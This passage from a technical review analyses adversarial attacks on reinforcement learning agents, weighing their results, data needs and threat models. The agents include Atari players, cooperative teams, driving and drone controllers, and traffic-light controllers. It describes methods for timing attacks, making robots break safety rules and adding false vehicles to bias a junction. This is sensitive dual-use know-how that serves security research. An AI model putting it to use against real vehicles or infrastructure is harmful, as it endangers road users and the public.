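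Attackers with more access can fill this gap by observing what happens after an attack. *SEBA*, the query-based attack by Huang and colleagues, also combines a model that predicts future images with one that estimates value, but it trains the value model on perturbed states and the victim's responses to them. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, even the attacker without access to the victim's network can interact with the environment and collect data from a substitute agent.

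*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a planner to predict how much an attack starting at each of the next several steps would reduce the action values of a team of agents. Calculating this directly would require simulating attacks in the environment, which would take Wolfpack a lot of computation and is impossible for a snooping attacker.

Good timing also doesn't reduce the access an attacker needs. Krish and Rahmati (2025), in *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, object that attacks on critical moments often assume, unrealistically, that the attacker can interfere at scattered, arbitrary times. The snooping method has this problem too, because the attacker must evaluate every action on every frame, even if it leaves most of them unaltered.

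### One altered frame, a later action

Zhao and colleagues propose a "time-bomb attack" for someone with only a brief opportunity. To try to change the victim's action at step t + n, the attacker alters one frame at step t and leaves the following frames alone. In their example, the attacker wants a truck carrying explosive fuel to crash five seconds later, so that there is time to get away.

The attack uses their sequence model's predictions of the victim's next ten actions. The attacker picks the predicted action for step t + n, computes how that prediction depends on the current frame, and changes the frame to alter the prediction. Because the later frames are unaltered, the attack must work mainly by changing the course of play. A different action now leads to different states, in which the victim may act differently. (If the victim stacks four frames, the altered one also stays in its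 input for three more steps.)

Zhao and colleagues trained the sequence model on a DQN agent and used it against A2C and Rainbow agents in the same games, so the attacker had no recordings of the victims. The table gives the percentage of attacks that changed the intended action, averaged over 20 runs. A delay of 0 means the current action. "One-step" is the fast gradient method, and "iterative" is projected gradient descent. The last column is the average over delays 1 to 9, including those not shown.

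| Game | Victim | Method | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | Average, 1–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | A2C | One-step | 61 | 52 | 57 | 70 | 66 | 56 | 62 |
| Pong | A2C | Iterative | 68 | 64 | 76 | 57 | 62 | 64 | 65 |
| Pong | Rainbow | One-step | 57 | 14 | 16 | 22 | 14 | 26 | 16 |
| Pong | Rainbow | Iterative | 62 | 8 | 14 | 8 | 16 | 18 | 14 |
| Space Invaders | A2C | One-step | 89 | 79 | 81 | 77 | 80 | 77 | 79 |
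| Space Invaders | A2C | Iterative | 70 | 83 | 83 | 83 | 89 | 79 | 84 |
| Space Invaders | Rainbow | One-step | 57 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 9 |
| Space Invaders | Rainbow | Iterative | 93 | 89 | 48 | 78 | 72 | 82 | 74 |

The attack usually changed the A2C agents' later actions, whatever the delay, but rarely changed the Rainbow agents', except with the iterative method in Space Invaders. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to Rainbow's greater complexity. But Rainbow extends DQN, the recorded agent's algorithm, so the victim more similar to the recorded agent was harder to attack. This suggests that the results depend more on how stable the victim's behaviour is than on how well the attacker's model represents it.

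These attacks used a large perturbation budget. With ε = 0.3 under L∞, each pixel can change by about 76 grey levels, ten times as much as in Inkawhich and colleagues' Pong illustration. Zhao and colleagues also show a Pong frame with an imperceptible perturbation, but its largest change is only 0.01. With ε above 0.7, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in every case, though such a change could erase much of the picture.

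### A timed attack or ordinary divergence?

Any disturbance that changes the victim's current action can lead to different game states, in which the victim's later actions will often differ too. A changed action at step t + 5 therefore doesn't show that the attacker controlled what happened at that step.

Zhao and colleagues turned off the agents' random exploration and reset the game's random seed for every episode. If that removed all the randomness, an unaltered run would repeat exactly, and the altered frame would have caused any later difference. That difference still wouldn't show that the attacker had chosen the timing.

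The A2C results look much like ordinary divergence. Pong and Space Invaders each offer six actions in their standard versions. If an agent used all six equally often, its actions at two unrelated moments would differ 1 − 1/6 = 83% of the time. An agent that favours some actions would have a lower baseline. The attacks on A2C in Space Invaders changed the later action in 79% and 84% of cases. Success also doesn't fall steadily as the delay grows, although planning nine steps ahead should be harder than planning one.

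The strongest evidence that the computed direction matters comes from the Rainbow agent in Space Invaders. With the same limit on each pixel, the iterative method changed the agent's later actions 74% of the time on average, compared with 9% for the one-step method. If any disturbance of that size were enough, the two methods should have done about equally well. But a direction that disrupts the victim's play generally may not change its action at a chosen time.

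Zhao and colleagues say this timing is an advantage over random noise, but their results for the delayed attack include no noise baseline. A fair test would start from the same game state and compare the computed perturbation with noise of the same size. It would also aim the attack at each step in turn and record changes to the agent's action at all ten steps. If the attacker controls the timing, an attack aimed at step 5 should change the action at step 5 more often than an attack aimed at step 2.

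The test should also check the actions before the chosen step. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that the victim immediately starts to follow a different path, so the truck might swerve before the attacker has left. They also note that the new path often has little effect on the score.

Lin and colleagues set a stricter standard for a different attack, which tries to lead the victim to a state chosen in advance. The attack succeeds only if the victim ends up close to that state, so ordinary divergence would rarely be enough. In three of five Atari games, it succeeded more than 70% of the time for targets less than 40 steps away. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made future frames harder to predict. But the attacker used the victim's own network, altered the input at every step, and replanned each time it saw where the victim had gone.

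## How much must be recorded, and where do recordings fall short?

A snooping attacker can't speed up its victim, so the more data a proxy needs, the longer the attacker must listen before attacking. Inkawhich and colleagues give their training settings but not the total amount of play, so the figures below are estimates.

### About four days of play

They let the trained victim play until it had filled a buffer with 100,000 pairs of state and label. They trained the proxy on this buffer for 30 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 64, then refilled the buffer with new play. They repeated this until they reached 2.5 million training iterations. If an iteration is one batch, each buffer provides

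100,000 × 30 / 64 = 46,875 iterations,

so the training used about 53 buffers, or 5.3 million recorded steps. An agent that acts on every fourth frame of a game running at 60 frames a second makes 15 decisions a second. At that rate, 5.3 million steps take about 99 hours.

The paper doesn't define an iteration or give the number of frames per step, and the conference version by Inkawhich and colleagues repeats the same settings without a link to code. An iteration usually means one update of the network's weights, and four frames per step is the usual setting for Atari agents. Other assumptions change the estimate a lot:

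| Meaning of "iteration" | Frames per step | Recorded steps | Playing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One batch of 64 | 4 | 5.3 million | 99 hours |
| One batch of 64 | 1 | 5.3 million | 25 hours |
| One recorded step | 4 | 2.5 million | 46 hours |
| One training example | 4 | 100,000 | 1.9 hours |

In the last case, a single buffer is enough, because 30 passes through it already provide 3 million examples.

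Even if 99 hours is right, it is the amount the researchers used, not the minimum an attacker needs. They chose the buffer method because it trained the proxies faster than learning from each step as it came, and they report no results for smaller recordings. They could also collect new data quickly, since a simulated Atari game can run much faster than 60 frames a second. Someone eavesdropping on a real vehicle would have to record four days of driving, or try training for longer on a shorter recording.

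Playing time is also a poor measure of how much an attacker can learn from a recording. If the game and the victim were deterministic and every game started the same way, the second game would repeat the first and add no information.

Other attacks use much smaller recordings, usually because the attacker has additional access. *CopyCAT* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2020) used 10,000 recorded frames, about 11 minutes of play at 15 steps a second, but its main attack also reads the victim's network. Fan and colleagues used 20 episodes of 300 steps each.

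| Attack | Recording | Additional access |
|---|---|---|
| Inkawhich and colleagues | About 5.3 million steps (estimate) | None |
| Zhao and colleagues | 500 episodes | None |
| Fan and colleagues | 6,000 steps | Practice in a matching environment |
| Hussenot and colleagues | 10,000 frames | The victim's parameters |

The CartPole copies in the section on different learning methods needed at most 5,000 observations, but they were also trained by playing the game. If a Pong game lasts 2,000 steps, the 500 episodes that Zhao and colleagues recorded come to a million steps, or 18.5 hours. Their attacks did barely better than noise, but their experiment differs from the snooping study in too many ways to attribute this to the smaller recording.

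### When the attack disturbs normal play

The recording shows how the victim plays without interference. Once an attack has forced a few mistakes, the game can reach states that rarely occur in the recording. The proxy has little data on these states, so its predictions and gradients become less reliable.

Zhao and colleagues noticed that their attacks became less effective as they went on, though they give no figures for the decline. They suggest that their model could not capture states it had never observed, but they did not test this explanation. They compare the decline to a well-known problem in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert from recordings. A small error takes the program into a state the expert never visited, where it is more likely to make further errors.

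A simple model shows how quickly this can get worse. Suppose a copy driving a car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake at each step, and after its first mistake it gets every later step wrong. Over 100 steps, it gets about 4.9 steps wrong on average, compared with 0.1 if it recovered immediately. Over 200 steps, it gets about 18.8 wrong, so doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples the errors.

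The comparison with attacks is inexact because the proxy never controls the game. When the proxy's gradients get worse, the attack weakens and the victim can return to normal play, where the proxy's predictions improve. Drift therefore limits an attack but doesn't necessarily end it. Suppose the attack changes the victim's action on 60% of steps in familiar states and 20% in unfamiliar ones. If the game spends equal time in each, the average success rate is 40%. If returning to familiar states takes four times as long as leaving them, the average is 28%.

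The game itself can also return the victim to a familiar position. Pong does this by restarting play after every point, but a vehicle that has left its lane has no such restart.

The model used by Zhao and colleagues may be especially prone to drift because its input includes the victim's past actions. After a successful attack, this history contains actions the victim would not normally have taken, even if the current frame looks ordinary. The action proxy in the snooping experiments doesn't have this problem.

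Inkawhich and colleagues don't report how the effect of their attacks changed during an episode, but their action proxy did about as much damage over whole episodes as the surrogate agent. The surrogate learned by trial and error and must have encountered many bad states, so severe drift should have given it a clear advantage. Drift was therefore probably modest in those four games, at least for the action proxy.

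One remedy in imitation learning is to ask the expert what it would do in the states missing from the recording. Zhao and colleagues call this active imitation learning, and they use only the passive kind because they can't query the victim. A snooping attacker has the same limit. It also can't alter a few frames, stop, record how the victim recovers with a clean view, and retrain the proxy on the result, because using the victim's response in this way would amount to a query.

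An attacker can also wait for the victim to make mistakes on its own. This works better if the victim still takes occasional random actions, as DQN agents often do to explore. Zhao and colleagues recorded agents with exploration turned off, so their recordings probably contained fewer recoveries from mistakes.

### Rare rewards

Rare rewards mainly affect the value proxy, which learns from returns. A Pong game ends when one side reaches 21 points, so if each game lasts 2,000 steps, a buffer of 100,000 states holds 50 games and between 1,050 and 2,050 points. Every state has a label, but states in the same rally get their labels from the same next few points, so all 100,000 labels depend on only one or two thousand outcomes. A large recording can therefore contain much less information about value than its size suggests.

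A recording can contain even less information if the victim plays very well. In CartPole, the agent earns one point for every step that the pole stays up. If the victim always keeps it up for the full 500 steps, the return from any given step is the same in every episode. The label then depends only on how much time is left, but the agent's input contains only the position and speed of the cart and the angle and speed of the pole. The value proxy can't infer the time left from these numbers unless they happen to follow a pattern as the episode goes on. An SR attacker could therefore record many episodes of this victim without learning that a tilted pole is dangerous.

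Fan and colleagues face a similar problem, because they want to cause safety violations but have only demonstrations of safe driving and flying. They train another agent in a matching environment and use the states it visits as a contrast. Without labels for actual violations, they then train a network to output −1 for the demonstrator's states and +1 for the other agent's. The attack pushes the victim towards states with a high output. A snooping attacker has no environment in which to generate such contrasting states.

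An SA attacker doesn't see rewards either, but this matters little if the attacker only wants to change the victim's action, because the action proxy doesn't use rewards.

### Actions inferred from the video

Without recorded actions, the attacker cannot train an action proxy directly, but some actions are easy to infer from the video. In Pong, an attacker could compare the paddle's position in successive frames, label each state "up", "down" or "still", and train an action proxy on those labels. The labels would be wrong whenever the paddle was against a wall or moving because of an earlier action. The attacker would also need to know which object the victim controls, which the S and SR threat models rule out. Inkawhich and colleagues report no test of this method and use the next-state proxy instead.

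A more general method would have to infer the actions from the video without instructions on what to look for. *SEBA*, by Huang and colleagues, uses video predictions to reduce the number of real interactions, but it still needs some.

### Random events

Inkawhich and colleagues attribute the next-state proxy's good result in Breakout to the absence of random or independently moving objects, but random movement and independent movement affect a proxy in different ways. The opponent's paddle in Pong, for example, is outside the agent's control but follows a fixed program, so its movement need not be random.

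Suppose a pixel's next value is f(x) plus random noise, where x is the current state. The best prediction under squared error is still f(x), so with enough data the proxy has the same gradient as it would without noise. But the noise makes f harder to learn. In a simple average, for example, four times the variance requires four times as many recordings for the same precision.

An object that moves predictably but independently of the agent causes a problem that more recordings can't solve. Even with a perfect proxy, the attack uses part of its budget on the pixels that predict this movement, whether or not they affect the victim's choice. In Pong, a longer recording will help much less if the main problem is the opponent's paddle than if it is random events.

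Randomness also makes returns vary more, which affects the value proxy. It affects the action proxy less, because the victim chooses its action from the current state, before any later random event.

Random choices by the victim can help the attacker because they show how likely the victim is to choose each action, whereas a deterministic agent reveals only the action it ranks highest. Suppose a PPO agent that samples its actions moves up 70% of the time and down 30% of the time in similar states. With 100 independent recordings of those states, the attacker can estimate the 70% with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. Randomness in the game or the victim also adds variety to the recording, including mistakes and recoveries, so it may reduce drift even though the attacker needs more data.

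### Changing frames that have already arrived

Inkawhich and colleagues limit what the attacker can observe, but let it alter more of the victim's input than their wireless camera example suggests. A camera normally sends one frame at a time, and the agent builds its four-frame input by keeping the last few frames in memory. Hussenot and colleagues therefore distinguish the observation, which the environment sends, from the state, which the agent builds from several observations.

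Inkawhich and colleagues perturb the state. Each frame appears in four successive states, so the attacker can alter the same frame in four different ways. A pixel in that frame might be 0.03 too bright in one state and 0.03 too dark in the next. An attacker editing the video feed cannot do this without also changing the agent's memory, because each frame passes through the feed only once.

Hussenot and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for realistic settings and allow changes only to new observations. Zhao and colleagues do the same, and explicitly rule out changes to earlier frames and to the agent's memory. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also calls attacks on observations more realistic. The wireless example could still work if the vehicle stacked the frames itself and sent all four at every step. Otherwise the attacker needs access to the computer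 that runs the victim. An attacker with that access might also be able to copy the network, which would make the recordings and proxies unnecessary.

Memory access can make an attack much stronger. If the victim's sensitivity is spread evenly over the four frames, changing only the newest frame has a quarter of the immediate effect of changing all four under L∞, and half under L2, for the same ε. The altered frame stays in the stack for three more steps. By the fourth step of the attack, all the frames carry perturbations, but the attacker computed three of them for earlier states, and they may no longer be harmful.

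The difference is greatest when the victim responds to movement. Suppose it measures movement at a pixel by subtracting the previous frame from the newest one. An attacker that can change both frames can add ε to the new one and subtract ε from the old one, which raises the measured movement by 2ε at every step. An attacker limited to new frames adds δₜ to frame t, where δₜ lies between −ε and ε. This changes the measured movement by

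δₜ − δₜ₋₁.

The sum of these changes over T steps is δ_T − δ₀, because the intermediate terms cancel. If the attack starts from an unaltered frame, δ₀ is 0 and the sum can't exceed ε, however long the attack lasts. With ε = 0.03 and 100 steps, the attacker with memory access can push the measurement up by a total of 6, while the restricted attacker can push it up by only 0.03. The restricted attacker can still cause a large error at a chosen moment, but it can't make a still object seem to move steadily in one direction.

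When the victim responds to an object's position in a single frame, the attacker can add the same change to every frame and have the same effect each time, because the changes don't cancel out.

### Full control through new frames alone

CopyCAT shows that an attacker limited to new frames can still be very effective. Hussenot and colleagues compute one mask for each action, a fixed pattern that makes the victim take that action whatever else is in the frame. For each action a, they look for the mask δₐ that maximises the average of

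log π(a | newest frame + δₐ, earlier frames)

over the 10,000 recorded frames. No pixel may change by more than ε, and a further term keeps the overall size of the mask down. During the attack, a separate policy chooses an action, and the attacker adds the corresponding mask to the next frame. This requires no gradient at that point, which matters because an agent making 15 decisions a second leaves the attacker only 67 milliseconds for each one.

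The experiments tested whether the masks could make a DQN agent play like a Rainbow agent, which scored higher in Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid, the three games used. A rise in the victim's score to Rainbow's level would show that the attack had controlled its behaviour over a whole game, not just disrupted it. The results are averages over five victims with 80 runs each. The games sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random.

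The masks produced the intended action more than 99% of the time and raised the victim's score to Rainbow's level. The fast gradient method, also limited to the newest frame, produced the intended action at most about 75% of the time in Space Invaders and never raised the score that far. In one example with ε = 0.03, the mask had an L2 norm of 0.78, while that of a fast gradient step would have been 2.52.

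The masks were computed from recordings of the victim's normal play, but they kept working while the victim followed another policy, which probably took it to unfamiliar states. An eavesdropper might therefore reduce drift by computing masks that work across many frames, instead of a new perturbation for each one. But Hussenot and colleagues had the victim's network, which gave them correct gradients in any state.

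They also tried a version without the victim's parameters, on the game Air Raid. They used four other DQN agents to compute 100 candidate masks for each action, then queried the victim to find the best one. The attack worked, but less well than with the victim's own network. They suggest that imitation models could be better substitutes. A snooping attacker could use an action proxy as the imitation model, but would have to choose a mask without testing the candidates on the victim.

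Even an attack on new frames assumes some knowledge of how the agent processes its input. Inkawhich and colleagues alter the frames after the agent's software has shrunk them and converted them to greyscale. An attacker editing the original video would have to find changes that survive this processing, and changes to frames the agent skips would have no effect.

The snooping experiments could use the same victims and proxies to measure how much less effective the attack is without access to the victim's memory. The attacker would use only the part of each proxy's gradient that belongs to the newest frame, and leave each altered frame in the victim's stack until it drops out.

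## Do attacks without queries work outside Atari games?

Outside Atari, an agent's input is often a short list of measurements instead of an image, which makes random noise harder to beat. Suppose a substitute's gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the victim's. By the linear estimate used earlier for Atari, an L2 step computed on the substitute has about 17 times the typical effect of noise when the input has 28,224 numbers. With 16 numbers, as in the traffic-light experiment, the same step has only 0.4 times the effect of noise. With an input this small, an attacker needs either a substitute that closely matches the victim or an attack that doesn't depend on the victim's gradient.

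### Teams of agents that stop agreeing

Andam and colleagues attack teams of cooperating agents by making the agents' observations disagree. If two agents have to intercept a moving target together and each sees it in a different place, they will probably miss it. The attacker can try to make them miss without modelling how either agent chooses its actions.

The first attacker reads and alters the observations of every agent. It knows the number of agents and the length and value range of each observation. It cannot see actions or rewards, query the agents or access the environment, so this is the S threat model applied to a team.

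The attacker trains an "alignment network" f on recorded observations. For each agent i, the network predicts the observation oᵢ from the observations of all the other agents, written o₋ᵢ. With N agents, training minimises

L(o) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖f(o₋ᵢ) − oᵢ‖².

During the attack the network stays fixed, and the attacker looks for the perturbation that makes its predictions as wrong as possible:

maximise L(o + δ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

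Andam and colleagues call this the Misalign attack and compute it in ten gradient steps of size ε/10.

Suppose two agents each observe the target's position as a single number, and the network has learned that the two numbers should be equal, so f(o) = o. The agents see 0.50 and 0.52, which gives L = 0.02² = 0.0004. With ε = 0.1, the attack moves the observations to 0.40 and 0.62, and L rises to 0.0484. If both agents had seen exactly 0.50, the gradient would have been zero and the attack could not have started. Inkawhich and colleagues had the same problem with proxies that output numbers, and solved it by adding a constant to the label. The Misalign attack instead gets its direction from the network's small errors, which may be partly arbitrary.

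The alignment network also contains little information about how the agents act. The next-state proxy has to predict what the victim will do, because the victim's action affects the next frame. The alignment network only compares observations from the same moment, so a perturbation can make its output very wrong without changing any agent's action.

### Perturbing without reading

The second attacker can alter observations but can't read them. It gives each agent a different row of a Hadamard matrix, multiplied by ε:

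δ = ε·H̃.

A Hadamard matrix H is a square d × d matrix whose entries are all +1 or −1 and which satisfies H·Hᵀ = d·I, where I is the identity matrix. This means that any two different rows are orthogonal: if you multiply them entry by entry and add the results, you get zero. H̃ contains one row for each agent. With three agents, four numbers per observation and ε = 0.1, the perturbations could be:

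| Agent | First number | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 2 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

For agents 1 and 2, the sum is 0.01 − 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.01 = 0. Every number moves by the full ε, so the attack also uses the whole budget. Andam and colleagues chose perpendicular rather than opposite directions because three or more directions can't all be opposite to one another.

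The method of building the matrix only works for sizes that are powers of two, so if an observation has 15 numbers, the attack alters 8 of them and leaves the other 7 unchanged.

Orthogonality should matter most for short observations, because long random-sign vectors are nearly orthogonal anyway. The cosine between two such vectors with d entries has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.35 for d = 8 and 0.06 for d = 256. The attack may have another advantage over ordinary noise because its formula doesn't change over time. An attacker can push each agent's observation in the same direction at every step, while independent noise keeps changing direction.

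### Results on 22 team tasks

Andam and colleagues tested both attacks on ten foraging tasks, in which agents collect food on a grid; six warehouse tasks, in which robots fetch shelves; and six StarCraft battles. The teams had 3 to 27 agents, and each observation had 15 to 351 numbers. In the main tests, the victims learned with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. Each point on the score curves is the average of the middle half of the scores from 50 episodes.

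The researchers compared the attacks with three others. A white-box attack used each agent's own network to lower the probability of its best action. An imitation attack did the same through an action proxy, which makes it an SA attack. The proxy and the alignment network were each trained on 5,000 steps of play. The third attack was a noise baseline, for which the researchers tried five kinds of noise, including random signs and a slowly drifting kind, and reported whichever did the most damage at each ε. This is a stricter test than either 2019 Atari experiment used.

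| Tasks | Compared with the imitation attack | Hadamard compared with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging (10) | Misalign or Hadamard did at least as well in 6 tasks | Consistently stronger |
| Warehouse (6) | Both came close in 5 tasks | Consistently stronger |
| StarCraft (6) | Misalign did better at many budgets in 5 tasks | No clear advantage in 3 tasks |

In two of the StarCraft battles, the Misalign attack did almost as well as the white-box attack. Surprisingly, it can beat the imitation attack without seeing the agents' actions, which the imitation attack relies on. This may be because the imitation attack targets each agent separately, while the Misalign attack targets the relations between agents. Or 5,000 steps may be too few to train a good action proxy. Andam and colleagues varied the amount of data for the Misalign attack but report no such test for the imitation attack, so a longer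 recording might reverse the ranking.

In some tasks where agents see little of their surroundings, an attacker gains nothing from computing its perturbations on recorded observations. The researchers' Hadamard attack did as well as their Misalign attack or better in the six foraging tasks where agents see only their immediate surroundings, and slightly better in the warehouse tasks with the shortest view. The researchers explain that observations overlap less in these tasks, so the alignment network is harder to train.

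Reading the observations does help an attacker that can alter only some of the agents. The attacker picks the agents whose observations the alignment network predicts best, on the theory that these observations contain information the whole team relies on. Andam and colleagues compared these targets with random ones, using Hadamard perturbations for both to isolate the effect of the choice. Choosing the targets lowered the score by a further 11.5% of its normal level on average in foraging, and by about 6% in the other benchmarks. The largest further drop was 58%, in a foraging task with two of three agents under attack, but in some cases attacking the chosen targets was slightly less effective than attacking random ones.

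A recording of 1,000 steps was enough for a strong Misalign attack, and recordings of up to 100,000 steps brought no consistent improvement. The Atari proxies needed an estimated 5.3 million steps or so, but they had to process images, while the alignment network works with at most a few hundred numbers per agent and only has to learn how simultaneous observations relate.

A team can also finish its task late without losing much of its score. In one fully visible foraging task, the Misalign attack lengthened episodes by 21% at ε = 0.15 and by 286% at ε = 0.75. In another task, with a limited view, it shortened episodes by 10% at ε = 0.15, so small perturbations do not reliably slow a team down.

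Andam and colleagues write that, for cooperative agents, threat models that give the attacker less than pairs of observations and actions have "remained unexplored". Inkawhich and colleagues had already attacked single agents using only states in 2019, with the next-state proxy. This proxy never outputs an action, so it is also an exception to the argument that a transferred attack requires a substitute policy.

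The Misalign attack does not directly apply to a single agent, because there are no teammates whose observations could be used to predict its own. Even against a team, the attacker must read every agent's observations at once, which may be harder than tapping one camera feed.

### Robot controllers and recordings of safe behaviour

Fan and colleagues have the more specific goal of making a vehicle or drone break a safety rule. Their attacker starts from 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour, which may come from the victim or another safe agent. The recordings contain the observation, action and next observation at every step, so they hold the same signals as an SA recording.

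The attacker uses three models:

- A dynamics model f predicts the next observation from the current observation and an action. It learns from the recordings alone.
- A constraint model ĉ, described earlier, gives low scores to states like those in the recordings and high scores to states visited by an agent that the attacker trains in a matching environment.
- A surrogate policy π̂, which is the final policy of that agent, stands in for the victim.

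At each step, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that maximises

ĉ(f(oₜ, π̂(oₜ + δ))).

The attack searches for a false observation that would make the surrogate take an action whose result looks unsafe. Only the surrogate receives the false observation, because the vehicle still moves from its true position.

Suppose the observation is a car's distance from the centre of a track, and a distance above 6 breaks the rule. The surrogate always steers back to 5, so π̂(o) = 5 − o, and the dynamics model adds the action to the position. At 5.9, the normal action is −0.9 and the car returns to 5.0. If the attacker reports 5.6 instead, the action is −0.6 and the car moves from 5.9 only to 5.3. If the dynamics model had also used the false position, it would have predicted 5.6 − 0.6 = 5.0. It would have predicted 5.0 for every other perturbation too, so the attack would appear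 to have no effect.

An attack through an action proxy only pushes the victim away from its usual action, while the full attack is also based on where a different action would lead. Fan and colleagues tested the difference on their small wheeled robot with two simpler attacks, which used the same surrogate but aimed only to change the robot's action as much as possible. The robot left the track in 10 of 25 runs under the simpler attacks, compared with the 17 of 19 already reported for the full attack. The researchers did not alternate the attacks from run to run, so conditions may have differed, but the full attack also had the higher average cost in all four comparisons made within one session.

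In the robot experiments, the attacker changed a list of 130 numbers containing the speed, the rate of turning and a compressed version of the camera image, not the camera image itself. To do this, an attacker would have to break into the robot's perception software.

The next table gives the number of safety violations per simulated episode, averaged over 50 episodes, at the largest budget in the main tests. The budgets are in each task's own units, so they can't be compared between tasks.

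| Task | ε | Violations without attack | Violations under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.20 | 1.1 | 124.8 |
| CarRun | 0.20 | 0.1 | 256.6 |
| DroneCircle | 0.05 | 0.2 | 54.8 |
| DroneRun | 0.20 | 0.0 | 256.1 |
| MetaDrive | 0.007 | 0.0 | 11.9 |

The first four tasks last up to 300 steps. MetaDrive is a driving simulator with episodes of up to 1,001 steps, where each step spent above 10 km/h counts as a violation.

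This damage would not have been visible from the victims' scores alone. In DroneRun, as the attack budget increased from smallest to largest, the reward under attack rose from 829 to 964, while violations rose from 9 to 256. Measuring only the score, as the Atari studies did, might have made the larger perturbation look less harmful.

The total number of violations can also be misleading, because a crash ends the episode and prevents further violations. In DroneCircle, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.20 increased the violation rate per step from 0.09 to 0.26. But the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%, so the total number of violations fell at the larger values of ε.

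In 7 of the 15 combinations of task and budget, the attack caused more violations than both attacks that could read the victim's estimates of future reward and cost, so these better-informed attacks do not set an upper limit on the violations an attack can cause. On the wheeled robot, for example, the victim's cost estimate hardly changed within the budget, and following its gradient mostly made the robot slow down.

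It is less clear how well the method would work without an environment. Fan and colleagues replaced the constraint model with three simpler scores that measure how far a predicted state is from the recorded ones. These scores require no contrasting behaviour. The table shows average violations at ε = 0.10. The noise figures come from a separate test of 20 episodes per task.

| Task | Uniform noise | Best simple score | Full constraint model |
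|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 39.1 | 62.6 | 96.8 |
| CarRun | 34.0 | 32.3 | 58.5 |
| DroneCircle | 11.7 | 17.8 | 43.2 |

The simple scores kept some advantage over noise in two tasks but none in CarRun. This version still used the surrogate policy trained in the matching environment. An SA attacker could replace that policy with an action proxy, since the recordings include actions, and the attack would then require no environment. The researchers do not report testing this combination.

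### False queues at a traffic light

The traffic-light attack by Saleh and colleagues is closer to snooping in the strict sense. The controller receives 16 numbers, the queue length and the first vehicle's waiting time in each of eight lanes. The attacker sees the four numbers from its own road and which of eight signal phases the controller chooses. The phase is the victim's action, so this is an SA attacker that sees a quarter of the state.

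The attacker trains its action proxy on two recorded episodes of normal traffic. This requires no rewards, queries or practice, so in principle someone at the roadside could do it without a simulator. But Saleh and colleagues collected the recordings and ran the attacks in a traffic simulator called SUMO, and have not tried the method at a real junction. They also give the attacker the exact phase of the traffic lights, which a driver might not be able to work out from the light on one road.

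To cause general delay, the attacker lowers the probability the proxy gives to the phase it would otherwise predict. To benefit its own road, the attacker raises the total probability of the phases that give that road a green light. In both cases, the attacker can only add vehicles to its own queues.

When the attack meant to cause general delay added as many as ten false vehicles per lane, the average wait fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds on the attacker's road but rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds on the others. The share of green time given to the attacker's road grew from 46% to 66%. The controller changed phase less often than before, so the delay came from favouring that road, not from time lost in switching.

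Even with up to 20 false vehicles per lane, the average wait under the attacked controller was 27.2 seconds, compared with 38.9 seconds under fixed signal times. An operator who noticed the attack and switched to fixed times would have made the delays worse.

The attack was almost as effective without access to the controller. In a separate test with ten false vehicles per lane, the attack through the proxy produced an average wait of 16.4 seconds, compared with 17.0 for an attack that used the controller's own gradient. The wait rose to 56.4 seconds when a white-box attacker could change any of the numbers in either direction, so the limits on what the attacker could alter affected the wait far more than its lack of access did.

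A version that attacked only at supposedly critical moments failed. It altered about 4% of the reports, and the average wait stayed at 5.2 seconds. Saleh and colleagues think its threshold would need adjusting for each junction, which is difficult for an attacker who can't run trials.

The size of the effect also depends on the victim. Across five independently trained controllers, ten false vehicles per lane raised the average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds. The wait reached 15.4 seconds for the controller in the main experiment, so that controller was unusually vulnerable. (The paper's limitations section, however, says that all results come from a single trained controller.) The main attack also worked when traffic was 20% lighter, raising the wait from 2.9 to 10.8 seconds, and when it was 20% heavier, raising the wait from 8.3 to 17.4 seconds.

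### Why "no-box" access still involves queries

Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, introduced the Behavior Imitation Attack (BIA), which makes a victim carry out a task that the attacker has chosen. In its "no-box" setting, the attacker sees the states that enter the victim's network but never sees its actions, which sounds like the S threat model. However, the attacker trains by giving the running victim false states and observing what happens next. If the true state is s and the attacker shows the victim ŝ, the next state s′ has the probability

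p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ)·p(s′ | s, a).

The next state therefore contains information about how the victim responded to an input the attacker chose. The attacker uses this information to choose better false states, so it is querying the victim in the sense used here, even though it never reads an action. A snooping attacker could not train BIA, which Fan and colleagues also class as an attack that needs queries.

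With this access, the attack often succeeded. Yamabe and colleagues gave the attacker 20 demonstrations of the desired behaviour and tested the attack on simulated robot arms that had learned the opposite task. For instance, the attacker tried to make an arm trained to open a window close it instead. With ε = 0.3 on standardised measurements, the no-box attack achieved its goal in at least 60% of episodes on six of ten tasks. Random noise did so in at most 22% of episodes on any task. The attack did about as well as a version that also saw the victim's actions. The researchers suggest this is because the simulated arms move predictably, so the attacker can infer the victim's action well enough from the next state.

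BIA worked poorly on images. In a small maze with image input, the version given the victim's actions raised the average reward for the attacker's goal only from 0.37 to 0.48, while an attack with access to the victim's network reached 0.92. The strong results on robot arms are therefore weak evidence of how well BIA would work against an agent that plays from a screen.

Yamabe and colleagues also propose a defence, time-discounted robust training. While the victim learns its task, an extra term penalises it for changing its action probabilities when its input changes slightly:

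λ · max Σₜ γᵗ · D_KL(π(· | sₜ) ‖ π(· | ŝₜ)).

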